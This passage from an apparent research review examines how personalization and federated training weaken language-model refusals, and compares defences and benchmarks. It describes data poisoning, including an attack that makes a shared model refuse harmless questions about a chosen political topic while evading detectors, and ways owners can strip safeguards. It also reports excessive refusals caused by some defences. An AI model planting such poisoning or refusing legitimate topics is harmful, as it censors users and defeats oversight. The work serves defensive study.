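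One solution is to run the detector in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the server's operator can't read. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) describes how such hardware can add up clients' data without exposing any individual contribution to the server. The same hardware could presumably score each update, calculate the weighted average and release only the result. Tao and colleagues did not test this.

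*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes two other options that use cryptography. One, PEAR, calculates how similar the updates are while they remain encrypted. The other, FedGT, borrows from group testing, the practice of testing pooled samples to find a few infected people. Group testing generally arranges clients in overlapping groups and checks each group's total, so a client that belongs to several suspicious groups becomes a suspect. This gives the server more information than one overall sum would, but less than every individual update would. With the encrypted approach, robust averaging requires many comparisons and distance calculations, which *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes as computationally demanding on encrypted data.

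Stronger privacy protections are making this kind of detection harder. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, describe a new Google system that combines cryptography with protected hardware. No server reconstructs one device's data, even inside the hardware, so a flaw in the hardware would not expose that data. Google built the system to collect statistics, not to train models. But if a developer trained a model this way, the hardware would hold no individual updates for a detector to read.

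A developer can avoid the conflict by testing and repairing only the combined model, as Ye and colleagues did. But the developer would not learn which clients poisoned the model, and those clients could do it again in the next training run.

How much this matters depends on who takes part. Google estimates that the groups of phones that train Gboard's models range from about 800,000 to 16.6 million. To control a fifth of the smallest group, an attacker would need about 160,000 phones, or software that could convincingly imitate them. When a training round clips each phone's update and takes a simple average over 6,500 phones, one phone has very little influence on the result. The simulations more closely resemble ten hospitals or companies training a model together, where one compromised member makes up 10% of the clients.

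### Harm from participants who mean none

A shared model can also become less safe without any attack. *FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "unintended data poisoning" for cases in which ordinary private data contains material that teaches a model to behave harmfully. Examples include angry emails, a programmer's work on insecure code and conversations about sensitive political subjects. The users who own this data mean well, and most would not know that it could affect anyone else's assistant.

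The data never leaves the phone, so any filter has to run there. Llama Guard 3, a guard model with 8 billion weights, is too large for that. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a classifier with 25 million weights to imitate its judgments.

The phones train the model on pairs of responses to the same request, teaching it to prefer one over the other. Before training, the classifier checks each request. If it flags a request as unsafe, the phone makes a standard refusal the preferred response and the original answer the rejected one, so the example trains the model to refuse.

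Zhu and colleagues simulated ten clients training a small Qwen model that already refused most harmful requests. About 40% of the roughly 16,000 training examples were harmful. The table shows the attack success rate on AdvBench:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Before federated training | 10.8% |
| After training on the unfiltered data | 30.8% |
| After training with flagged examples removed | 25.6% |
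| After training with flagged answers replaced by refusals | 14.0% |

Cleaning did not make the model much more likely to refuse harmless requests. The cleaned model refused 5.6% of safe requests on a benchmark that tests for this, compared with 7.2% for the original model. But cleaning did not undo all the damage. On a test of whether models avoid repeating common falsehoods, the cleaned model scored 38.9%, compared with 33.9% for the model trained on unfiltered data and 45.8% for one trained only on harmless data.

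Removing the flagged examples helped surprisingly little. Zhu and colleagues argue that a model needs examples of refusals to learn which requests to refuse. The classifier may also have missed some toxic examples. Or the remaining data, mostly helpful answers, may have weakened refusals by itself, as harmless data often does.

The experiment used no ordinary messages, so it is weak evidence that they are dangerous. Zhu and colleagues built the toxic data from public safety datasets that paired harmful requests with answers that complied. In one dataset, they swapped the labels so that training would favor the worse response. An angry email to a landlord is very different from a reply that gives dangerous instructions, and few people's archives would be 40% harmful. The results show that on-device cleaning can work when toxic data is common and easy to recognize.

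The cleaning would also work with secure aggregation, because it finishes before a phone sends anything, but a participant trying to poison the model could turn it off.

### Teaching a shared model to refuse

An attacker can also train a shared model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen topic, which could amount to censorship or discrimination. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) simulated this attack with ten clients training Llama 2 together for 30 rounds. The honest clients' training data included some examples of refusing harmful requests.

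With one malicious client in ten, the shared model refused 59% to 66% of questions about the chosen topic, depending on the method and averaged over four topics. With two, it refused 95% to 98% of questions about the US Democratic Party. Four existing defences hardly helped, although two used robust averaging and two tried to identify and remove suspicious updates. With these defences running, the model still refused 91% to 97% of questions about the party but only 2% to 11% of questions on other topics.

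Most standard tests would not reveal the problem. Helpfulness was nearly unchanged, and the model's safety score on harmful requests fell only from 95% to between 85% and 91% with the defences in place. The attack success rate does not count refusals of harmless requests.

Al Mamun and colleagues suggest that this attack is hard to detect because the model already refuses some requests. The attacker only has to extend that behavior to a new topic, which takes a smaller change than teaching the model something new. In their measurements, the malicious updates were closer to the previous shared model than the honest updates were. A method that looks for unusually large or distant updates would therefore tend to accept the malicious ones.

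A trained detector might not do better. In a separate test outside federated learning, Al Mamun and colleagues used some examples of this attack to train a classifier that reads LoRA adapters. It still classified all ten test adapters poisoned this way as harmless, although it detected adapters poisoned in other ways.

Repairing the model afterwards may also be harder than restoring lost refusals. When the researchers trained a poisoned model on 1,000 harmless examples about cricket, it still refused 19% to 27% of questions about the attacker's chosen topics after 150 passes over the data. A more targeted repair might work better, but the developer would first have to find out which topic the attacker chose.

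The developer holds the shared model, so it can look for such a topic by asking harmless questions about many subjects and comparing refusal rates. A narrow target would be harder to find. In another test outside federated learning, Al Mamun and colleagues trained models to refuse questions about the Democratic Party only when they concerned healthcare policy. Poisoning 0.2% of the training data made the models refuse about three quarters of those questions. A test that asked about the party in general could easily miss these refusals.

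## Can the training itself be designed to preserve refusals?

Several training methods preserve most refusals when a model learns from harmless data, and some seem to need little enough computation to run on a phone. But they protect only people who use the training program that came with the device. A platform owner, the company that controls the operating system or service through which a local model runs, can write that program without seeing any of the data. Apple, for example, could add fifty refusals to every overnight training session on an iPhone without the user's messages leaving the phone. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it with Unsloth can leave out any step. Unless a device can prove which program it ran, the developer has to trust the user's account of how the model was trained.

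Kim and colleagues showed that the training program's default settings matter for preserving refusals. In their iPhone runs, Geyko and colleagues used a low learning rate, 0.00001, which should help. But they trained on one example at a time, because larger batches need more memory, and Qi and colleagues found that smaller batches weaken safety more. A training program could avoid this problem by adding up the gradients from several examples before it changes the adapter, which takes little extra memory.

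### Adding refusals to the user's data

The most direct defence is to mix safety examples into the training data. The developer ships a small file of harmful requests paired with refusals, and usually some harmless but dangerous-sounding requests paired with helpful answers. The device shuffles these examples into the owner's data and trains as usual.

*Unforgotten Safety* tests a version of this called SafeInstr on Llama 2. The test was harder than ordinary personalization because 10% of the user's data was harmful. After standard training on math problems, the attack success rate was 76.7%. Adding safety examples equal to 5% of the user's data reduced it to 5.8%, while math accuracy fell only from 22.4% to 21.4%.

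The larger drawback is that the model may start refusing harmless requests. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B to write code, then summarize German text, then answer science questions. They used 5,000 examples for each task and mixed in the same 500 safety examples each time. By the end, the model's attack success rate was an average of 51.1 percentage points below the original model's, but its refusal rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous had risen by 53.4 points. Such an assistant would be nearly useless to the pharmacist who wants help with messages about overdoses.

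It is also unclear how many safety examples a phone should use. For a user with 36 records, 5% is about two examples. Fifty examples would outnumber the personal records and might make the model refuse too often.

### Treating lost refusals as forgetting

Continual learning is the study of how to teach a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. *Unforgotten Safety* treats refusing as the old task and personalization as the new one and adapts several existing methods to this problem.

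Dark Experience Replay (DER) also uses safety examples, but it trains the model to keep its original predictions on them instead of copying a written refusal. For each example, it stores the scores that the original model gave to every possible next token. Training then minimizes

loss = task loss + λ × average of (new score − original score)²

where λ sets how strongly the method resists change.

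A-GEM compares two gradients at each step, g from the user's data and s from the safety examples. If they conflict, meaning that their product g·s is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

g(new) = g − (g·s / s·s) × s

For example, if g is (3, −1) and s is (0, 2), the new gradient is (3, 0). The model still learns from the first component but not from the second, which would have weakened refusals.

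Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalizes changes in the model's final internal states on the user's own data, so it needs no safety examples. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) uses Fisher information to find the weights that matter most for safety and penalizes changes to them.

The table shows results for Llama 2 after training on entirely harmless data.

| Method | Attack success after math | Math accuracy | Attack success after code | Code accuracy |
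|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

These gains may be larger than they would be for a commercial assistant. The researchers safety-trained Llama 2 themselves on 10,000 examples, and ordinary training then damaged its safety far more than most studies of finished assistants report. DER and A-GEM also took their safety examples from that training set.

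LwF looks attractive for private data because the developer doesn't have to ship any harmful requests. In tests where 10% of the math data was harmful, the LwF model refused only 3% of harmless but sensitive requests, compared with 14.4% for DER. It failed when the harmful share reached 20%, but a well-meaning user's data should rarely contain that much. Its effect on learning is more worrying, since it cut Mistral's math accuracy from 49.8% to 36.6%.

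Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested matching the original scores without training on written refusals. Mistral's attack success rate ended 5.4 points below the original model's, and its refusals of harmless requests rose by only 5.1 points. This is close to what a developer wants from personalization, because the personalized model behaves much like the one the developer tested. It will probably still answer any harmful requests that the original model answered. Combining both kinds of training reduced the excess refusals, but on Mistral it also lost some of the safety gain. Task scores stayed about the same, so a developer who tested only the new task would not notice the extra refusals.

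Another method, Lisa, alternates between training on the user's data and training on safety data, but its results are inconsistent. *Unforgotten Safety* reports an attack success rate of 0% after harmless math training with Lisa. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing such defences, reports rates of up to 39% after harmless training, compared with 12% to 25% for ordinary LoRA and a defence called Vaccine. Lisa did better than ordinary LoRA when the data contained harmful examples. A developer who chose Lisa for its results on poisoned data could therefore weaken refusals for users whose data is harmless.

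### Leaving out risky tokens

Training could also skip the parts of the user's data that do the most damage. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, propose a method called TOSS that does this one token at a time:

1. Train one copy of the model on harmful answers and another on useful ones.
2. Run both copies over the user's data and score each token in the responses.
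3. Leave the highest-scoring 10% of tokens out of the training loss. The model still reads them as context but does not learn to produce them.

The score is

score = log P(harmful copy) − log P(useful copy)

where each P is the probability that the copy gave to the token. A token with a probability of 0.2 under the harmful copy and 0.02 under the useful one scores log 10, or about 2.3.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare answers from a model trained with TOSS and an ordinarily trained one, where a 50% preference rate means no difference. When about a fifth of the training data was harmful, GPT-4o preferred the TOSS model's answers 88.8% and 87.5% of the time on two safety benchmarks. When the data was harmless but included some examples chosen because they weaken safety, the rates were only 57.6% and 55.8%. TOSS did not make the model less useful in either case, but it offers a well-meaning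 user a fairly small gain in safety.

The method also needs a harmful copy of the model. This can be a LoRA adapter small enough to fit on a phone, but an owner who extracted it could attach it to the assistant and remove many of its refusals. A developer might avoid this by scoring tokens with a much smaller model. Li and colleagues found that selections made with an 8-billion-weight Llama also helped when they trained models with 1 and 3 billion weights, but they did not test whether a smaller model's selections help a larger one. A weak harmful copy can also make the trained model less safe. When they trained the copy on only 500 examples, the resulting Llama 2 model did worse on one safety benchmark than with no defence.

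### Projecting the adapter onto a safety subspace

SafeLoRA lets training run normally and then corrects the finished adapter. Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe how it compares the weights of an aligned chat model with those of the same model before that training. For each adapted matrix, call the difference V:

V = W(aligned) − W(unaligned)

SafeLoRA uses V to build an approximate projection:

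C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

Here Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. Multiplying the adapter's update, BA, by C favors the directions in which alignment changed the weights most. SafeLoRA replaces BA with CBA only if the cosine similarity between them is below a cutoff, usually 0.5, where 1 means that their directions are identical.

This correction needs no safety examples or further training, and it doesn't make the adapter larger. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, C takes up about 34 MB at 16 bits per number, and a phone could load one such matrix at a time. The developer should compute C in advance and not ship V, because an owner could subtract V from the assistant's weights and recover the model from before it was trained to refuse.

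Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared SafeLoRA with ordinary LoRA on four models and four tasks. The table shows some of their results for the most accurate version from each method.

| Model and task | LoRA accuracy | LoRA unsafe answers | SafeLoRA accuracy | SafeLoRA unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, math | 35.8% | 11.2% | 32.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama 1B, science | 55.4% | 10.8% | 47.4% | 8.3% |
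| Llama 8B, math | 68.5% | 6.9% | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama 8B, science | 74.1% | 3.6% | 69.9% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 8B, math | 76.8% | 7.0% | 81.6% | 5.9% |
| Qwen 8B, science | 77.7% | 5.7% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

SafeLoRA led to fewer unsafe answers than ordinary LoRA in 11 of the 16 combinations and more in five, though two of these differences were negligible. The largest improvements were in the Qwen models after multiple-choice training, but ordinary LoRA's high rates there were partly due to the judge's errors. Choosing the safest version of a model instead of the most accurate one could erase most of what it had learned. For the larger Llama, this choice cut unsafe answers to 2.5% after math training, but it also lowered accuracy to 49.7%, only 3.8 points above the 45.9% measured before training.

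SafeLoRA also did poorly in *Unforgotten Safety* when 10% of the data was harmful, with attack success rates between 24.4% and 72.4%. These independent tests suggest that a developer would have to check SafeLoRA separately for each model and kind of data, which is difficult when the data is private.

A related method, SaLoRA, works during training. It uses a small set of harmful requests, 64 by default, to build a fixed module that limits how much the adapter can change the model's internal states on such requests. The developer could build this module before release. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested defences from different stages of fine-tuning under the same conditions and found that how well a defence works depends on the model's architecture and whether it has already had safety training. A good result for SaLoRA on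 one model may not carry over to another.

Many comparisons of these methods focus on poisoned data, which has harmful examples mixed in. *CSULoRA* (2026), which compares SafeLoRA, SaLoRA and others, reports that harmless training weakened safety inconsistently across datasets and settings, so it uses poisoned data instead. This makes the methods easier to rank, but the ranking may not hold for ordinary personalization.

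### Protecting the directions linked to refusal

*RefusalGuard* freezes all the model's weights and trains small edits to its internal states instead. Before training, the developer finds a few directions in those states that are linked to refusing and stores them as the columns of a matrix, R. Training then minimizes

loss = task loss + λ × ‖RRᵀ(h′ − h)‖²

where h is an internal state and h′ is the same state after the edit. Multiplying by RRᵀ picks out the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions, so the model pays a penalty for changing those and can change the rest freely.

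RefusalGuard works well when the training data is harmless. After training on medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 35% on AdvBench with ordinary LoRA and 4% with RefusalGuard, while accuracy fell from 79.2% to 77.5%. Training on math and general instructions gave similar results. In a separate test that varied only λ, raising it from 0 to 0.1 cut attack success from 41% to 12% and barely changed usefulness. Raising it to 0.5 cut attack success to 7% but lowered usefulness by about three points.

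These figures come from the paper that introduced the method, and its comparison may make the method look better than it is. In that paper, ordinary LoRA training on math gave an attack success rate of 36%, far above the 6.9% of unsafe answers that Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured with different settings and tests. A developer that already used careful settings would gain less from the method.

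Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also cast some doubt on the idea behind RefusalGuard. In their experiments with Mistral, training on written refusals moved the refusal direction further than matching the original scores did, yet it produced the safer model. After the same training, Llama mostly kept refusing even when they removed the direction from its internal states. These results don't refute RefusalGuard, because they concern a single direction and RefusalGuard protects several. But they do mean a device cannot check whether a model is safe just by measuring how far one direction has moved.

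RefusalGuard would need very little storage on a phone. Four directions take up about 33 kB per layer in a model whose internal states contain 4,096 numbers, and the developer can extract them in advance. The main obstacle is software, since the phone would have to support edits to internal states as well as LoRA adapters.

### Repairing the model after training

A device could also let refusals weaken and then restore them. In earlier experiments, restoring them took only 1 to 50 safety examples. On the iPhone that Geyko and colleagues tested, one pass over 50 examples of 200 tokens each would take about two minutes.

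*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) suggests that such a repair should use LoRA. Training a LoRA adapter only on harmful requests and safe responses brought attack success close to zero on unfamiliar jailbreaks, with little loss of general performance. Updating all the weights on safety data alone badly damaged general performance. The study added safety to a general model, so it does not show whether a repair would also remove some of the owner's style.

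Repair seems less reliable after severe damage. Li and colleagues tested two methods on the dataset in which about a fifth of the examples were harmful. SafetyLock, which adjusts internal states without training, made almost no difference. Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to divert harmful internal states, did worse than no repair. GPT-4o preferred its answers only 40.3% and 44% of the time on the two safety benchmarks. Yet in *RefusalGuard*, where the harmful data was only ten examples, Circuit Breakers cut the success rate of AdvBench attacks on Llama from 70.5% to 23%. Accidental damage from personal data is usually closer to this milder case.

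### What would fit on a phone

Memory limits rule out less than one might expect, because a phone can compute the original model's predictions without storing a second copy of it. It can switch off the personal adapter, run the frozen model and switch the adapter back on. A second copy at 4 bits per weight would take up 1.5 GB of the about 1.9 GB that the iPhone had to spare while it trained a 3-billion-weight model.

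Recalculating the scores also solves a storage problem with DER. Llama 3 models score about 128,000 possible tokens at each step, so storing every score for 250 responses of 100 tokens each would take about 6.4 GB. Recalculating them takes some extra time but almost no storage.

| Method | What the developer would ship | Extra work for the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples in the data | A small file of requests and answers | Training on a few more examples |
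| DER | The same kind of file | Those examples, plus a run without the adapter for each |
| A-GEM | The same kind of file | A second gradient at each step, which could nearly double the time |
| LwF | Nothing | A run without the adapter for each personal example |
| TOSS | Two reference adapters, one of them harmful | Two runs over the personal data before training |
| SafeLoRA | One matrix C for each adapted matrix | A short calculation after training |
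| RefusalGuard | A few directions per layer | A small penalty at each step |
| Repair | A small file of refusals | A few minutes of training at the end |

DER with a few dozen examples seems the best choice for now, followed by a short repair if a refusal test still shows a loss. Two separate studies support DER, and it is designed to preserve the behavior that the developer tested. RefusalGuard could be better and need less compute if other researchers reproduce its results. SafeLoRA needs little compute but is too unpredictable to use without testing, and TOSS benefits ordinary users too little to justify putting a harmful adapter on their phones.

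This ranking rests on server experiments and arithmetic, because apparently no one has published a test of these methods during personalization on a phone. The nearest evidence comes from *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026). A soft prompt is a short series of trained vectors that the software places before the user's text. In tests that included measurements on device hardware, soft prompts made models safer with less than 10% extra computation, whereas running a second model for safety doubled the computation. They also balanced safety and usefulness better than LoRA adapters trained for safety. But a soft prompt that works on the shipped model might stop working once a personal adapter changes that model.

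There is even less evidence about personalization that continues for months. *SafeAnchor* (2026), which proposes a defence for models that adapt to one subject after another, says that earlier methods address only a single round of training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's study comes closer to continuous personalization, with three rounds. Without a defence, both Mistral and Llama ended with higher attack success rates than they started with, and the result depended heavily on which task came last. A phone's model could therefore pass a refusal test in March and fail it in April after learning from a different kind of data.

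Discarding the old adapter each time and training a new one from the shipped model would stop the damage from building up, but it would take longer. At the speeds Geyko and colleagues measured, training on 80 new emails of 200 tokens each would take about nine minutes, while retraining on all 1,000 emails would take nearly two hours.

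## Can a model be built so that later training does not remove its safeguards?

No known method reliably preserves a model's refusals when its owner sets out to remove them. However, some methods reduce how much training on harmless data weakens those refusals. Leaving dangerous material out of a model's original training data can also make the missing knowledge slow to restore.

These methods act before release, so the protection is in the weights and does not depend on which training program the user runs.

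Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removing them harder. Researchers often measure tamper resistance by how many training steps (updates to the weights) a safeguard survives. Papers that introduce a defence often report that it survives harmful training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but in other researchers' tests, the best result for such defences is several hundred steps.

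Personalization can easily involve that many steps. Geyko and colleagues used one example per training step on their iPhone, so three passes over 36 records would take 108 steps, and three passes over 1,000 emails would take 3,000. A step on a harmless email should do much less damage than a step on a harmful example, but there may be many more harmless steps.

### Rehearsing the attack

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) prepares a model for harmful training by simulating it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) describe the method in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. Each round works roughly like this:

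1. The developer copies the current weights and trains the copy on harmful examples for several steps, as an attacker would.
2. The developer measures how strongly the attacked copy prefers harmful answers to refusals.
3. The developer changes the original weights so that the same attack would leave the model more inclined to refuse.

This gives TAR an objective with two levels. The simulated attacker trains from whatever weights the developer provides, and the developer looks for weights from which such attacks do little damage:

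minimize over θ: average over attacks of L(attack(θ)) + λ × R(θ)

θ stands for the weights the developer will release, and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. L is high when the attacked model tends to give harmful answers. R is high when the model predicts ordinary text badly or when its internal states on that text differ from those of the original model, and λ sets how much R counts. Unlike ordinary safety training, which rewards refusals from the current model, TAR rewards refusals that remain after an attack meant to remove them.

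TAR's main weakness is that it prepares the model only for attacks the developer simulates. Casper and colleagues say that TAR and similar methods each train against a narrow class of tampering. A person's private messages are unlikely to resemble any of those simulated attacks, so it is unclear how much TAR would help a well-meaning user.

### Disrupting harmful internal states

Circuit breaking disrupts how the model processes harmful text. This could in principle be harder to reverse than ordinary refusal training, which has much of its effect on the first few words of a response. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) explains that the training aims to keep the model's internal states unchanged on ordinary text while making them orthogonal to the original states on harmful text (a cosine similarity of 0), so that the model loses the information it would need to continue.

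Developers can combine this with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal states to provoke harmful output and trains the model to behave safely anyway. Another variant, CRL, adds contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent different kinds of input differently.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether circuit breaking survives harmless training. They used it to suppress a model's knowledge of biology related to bioweapons, then fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles. The defence quickly stopped working. The articles were not about dangerous biology, so the knowledge was evidently still in the weights.

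*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites a similar result for unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget something. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke some of the best unlearning methods. If this also happens on phones, such a safeguard could fail once the model has trained on a user's first few emails.

### Models that lose ability when misused

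A developer can also try to make harmful training ruin the model. Kuo and colleagues describe a method of this kind called SEAM. It trains the model so that the gradients from harmful answers and from ordinary text point in opposite directions. A small training step on harmful data then changes the model's loss on ordinary text, which measures its prediction errors, by roughly

change ≈ −η × (g(harmful) · g(ordinary))

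where η is the learning rate and each g is a gradient. If the product of the gradients is −2 and the learning rate is 0.01, each step raises the loss on ordinary text by about 0.02. An attacker who kept going would end up with a model that complied with harmful requests but wasn't much good at anything.

The formula is symmetrical, so training on ordinary text should also make the model worse at producing harmful answers. Personalization might therefore strengthen the safeguard if the user's data resembles the text the developer used. But some harmless examples, perhaps including a pharmacist's messages about overdoses, have gradients similar to those of harmful ones, and training on them could make the whole assistant worse. The pharmacist would at least notice garbled drafts, but could miss lost refusals for months.

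Kuo and colleagues also showed that simple attacks can get past both TAR and SEAM.

### TamperBench

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a later version of SafeTuneBed, is the most thorough independent comparison of such defences. It tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences such as TAR, circuit breaking and CRL.

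Each model underwent nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, one using LoRA and the other updating all the weights. Six fine-tuned it on harmful data, and one disturbed its internal states while it ran. For each combination of model and tampering, an automated search tried 40 training configurations and kept the one that did the most harm.

The training settings used to test a defence can determine whether it appears to work. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), Rosati, Zeng and colleagues measured how many training steps it took to restore biology knowledge that the TAR defence had suppressed. At four of the five learning rates they tried, accuracy on a biology test passed 60% within about 66 to 126 steps. At the lowest rate, accuracy was still 31% after 510 steps, so a study that used only that rate would have made TAR look very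 strong.

TamperBench measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 for whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. These scores are not directly comparable to attack success rates because they measure the quality of the harmful help.

Hossain and colleagues also excluded configurations that lowered a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10% of its original value. Without this limit, the most harmful configuration for one Qwen model cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. The resulting model scored as very harmful on StrongREJECT but probably couldn't have given much practical help.

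Even with the cap, every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models did no better. After LoRA training on harmful data, a 70-billion-weight Llama scored 0.93, while its 8-billion-weight counterpart scored 0.83.

Ordinary instruction and safety training had no consistent effect on tamper resistance. After tampering, Qwen 3 models with this training were generally less harmful than those without it. In the Llama 3 family, the trained models were usually more harmful, apparently because they gave better answers to harmful requests.

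TAR lowered the worst-case score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also greatly reduced the model's general performance. Before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 8 percentage points of the gap, and wrong answers accounted for the rest. The TAR model would be a poor choice as an assistant, and it still gave harmful help after the worst attack.

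Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to each of three models themselves, using the original papers' recommended settings. With four of the defences, average harmfulness after deliberate attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended level on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, and attacks still produced average harmfulness of at least 0.70. The seventh, TAR, lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

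### Resisting accidents is easier

TamperBench's results are discouraging for a developer who wants to stop determined owners, but some are better for one who wants to protect well-meaning users. The table shows harmfulness scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers tuned the defences in the last three rows to the weakened attack.

| Model | Defence | Tampering | Without defence | With defence |
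|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | CRL | Harmless training, average | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | CRL | Deliberate attacks, average | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | A version of TAR | Weakened attack | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3-8B | Booster | Weakened attack | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | Booster | Weakened attack | 0.56 | 0.07 |

CRL reduced harmfulness after harmless training by about a quarter but did almost nothing against deliberate attacks. The model defended with CRL scored about the same on MMLU-Pro as the undefended model. Testing CRL only against attackers would have made it look useless, although it could help many ordinary users.

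The scores for harmless training probably overstate the danger to those users, because the search picked the most damaging of 40 configurations and a platform owner would choose settings that do less damage. CRL might then have less damage to prevent. Hossain and colleagues did not report how well it works with such settings.

The weakened attack used at most 64 training steps, and only 2% of its data was harmful. This is a reasonable approximation of training on a personal archive that contains a few harmful items, although a phone would often train for more than 64 steps. Before testing, the researchers tuned each defence's settings to work best against this attack. Booster, which trains a model to be less affected by harmful updates, prevented most of the harm on Qwen but much less on Llama.

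The tuned defences still reduced the model's ability. Tuned Booster lowered the MMLU-Pro score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 8 percentage points, compared with 14 at its default settings. Against a full-strength LoRA attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every version of the two defences. A developer could therefore tune a defence to give real protection against accidents, but should not rely on it to stop attackers.

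Accidental damage to a safeguard is understandably easier to resist than a deliberate attack. An attacker can try 40 configurations and keep the one that weakens the safeguard most, while a phone trains the model once with the settings it came with. An attacker also chooses data to break the safeguard, while most personal data would break it only by chance.

Researchers are starting to treat accidental change as a separate problem from deliberate tampering. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) examines whether clean, unrelated data could later teach a released model a forbidden capability, and aims to prevent this without making the model less useful. This is closer to a phone owner's situation than most work on tamper resistance is, although it concerns what a model can do rather than what it refuses to do.

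### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

TamperBench tested only defences meant to preserve refusals. A developer can instead remove material on a dangerous subject from the data used in the first and longest phase of training, so that even if the model stops refusing, it can provide little information on that subject. Testing this defence requires measuring how much information the model can provide instead of how often it complies.

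O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology related to bioweapons out of training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. In the strictest version, the researchers removed all flagged documents, which were about 8% of the documents in the main training phase and 9% in a shorter final phase. In a milder version, they ran the flagged documents from the final phase through a classifier and kept those it labeled harmless.

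Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of other knowledge. However, a developer can't apply the method to a finished model without retraining it from scratch.

To test tamper resistance, the researchers fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the dangerous subject that filtering had removed. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with circuit breaking. 300 million tokens is about 500 times what a phone would process in three passes over 1,000 emails. Training on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' knowledge of that subject.

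The researchers also tried replacing the filtered documents with false ones, so that the models would learn wrong facts about bioweapons. This didn't clearly improve on filtering alone. Training on the false documents often raised the models' scores, perhaps because text that sounded like biology helped them guess the answers to multiple-choice questions.

A later test by Rosati and colleagues was less favorable. At the highest learning rate they tried, the strictly filtered model's accuracy on a biology test passed 60% after about 126 steps. At a third of that rate, accuracy reached only 48% after 510 steps. O'Brien and colleagues had used a rate between these two.

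The tests may also have measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues found that a program could score 46% on the full set of questions by always picking the longest answer, so they removed questions that models could answer without reading them. Rosati and colleagues appear to have used the full set, so some of the recovery could be skill at multiple-choice tests rather than restored knowledge. Still, the claim of resistance to 10,000 steps may hold only for certain training settings.

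Filtering training data does not protect refusals in general. Casper and colleagues conclude that it seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests. It also seems to fail for narrower scientific topics. A model doesn't need specialist knowledge to write a threatening message or a fraudulent email, so leaving out virology would not prevent either.

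### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filtering is harder when a dangerous skill is closely tied to a useful one. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion weights. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that Moonshot had removed data related to cyberattacks from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general coding skills.

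*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore prevented 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points that the new training would otherwise have added, or about a sixth.

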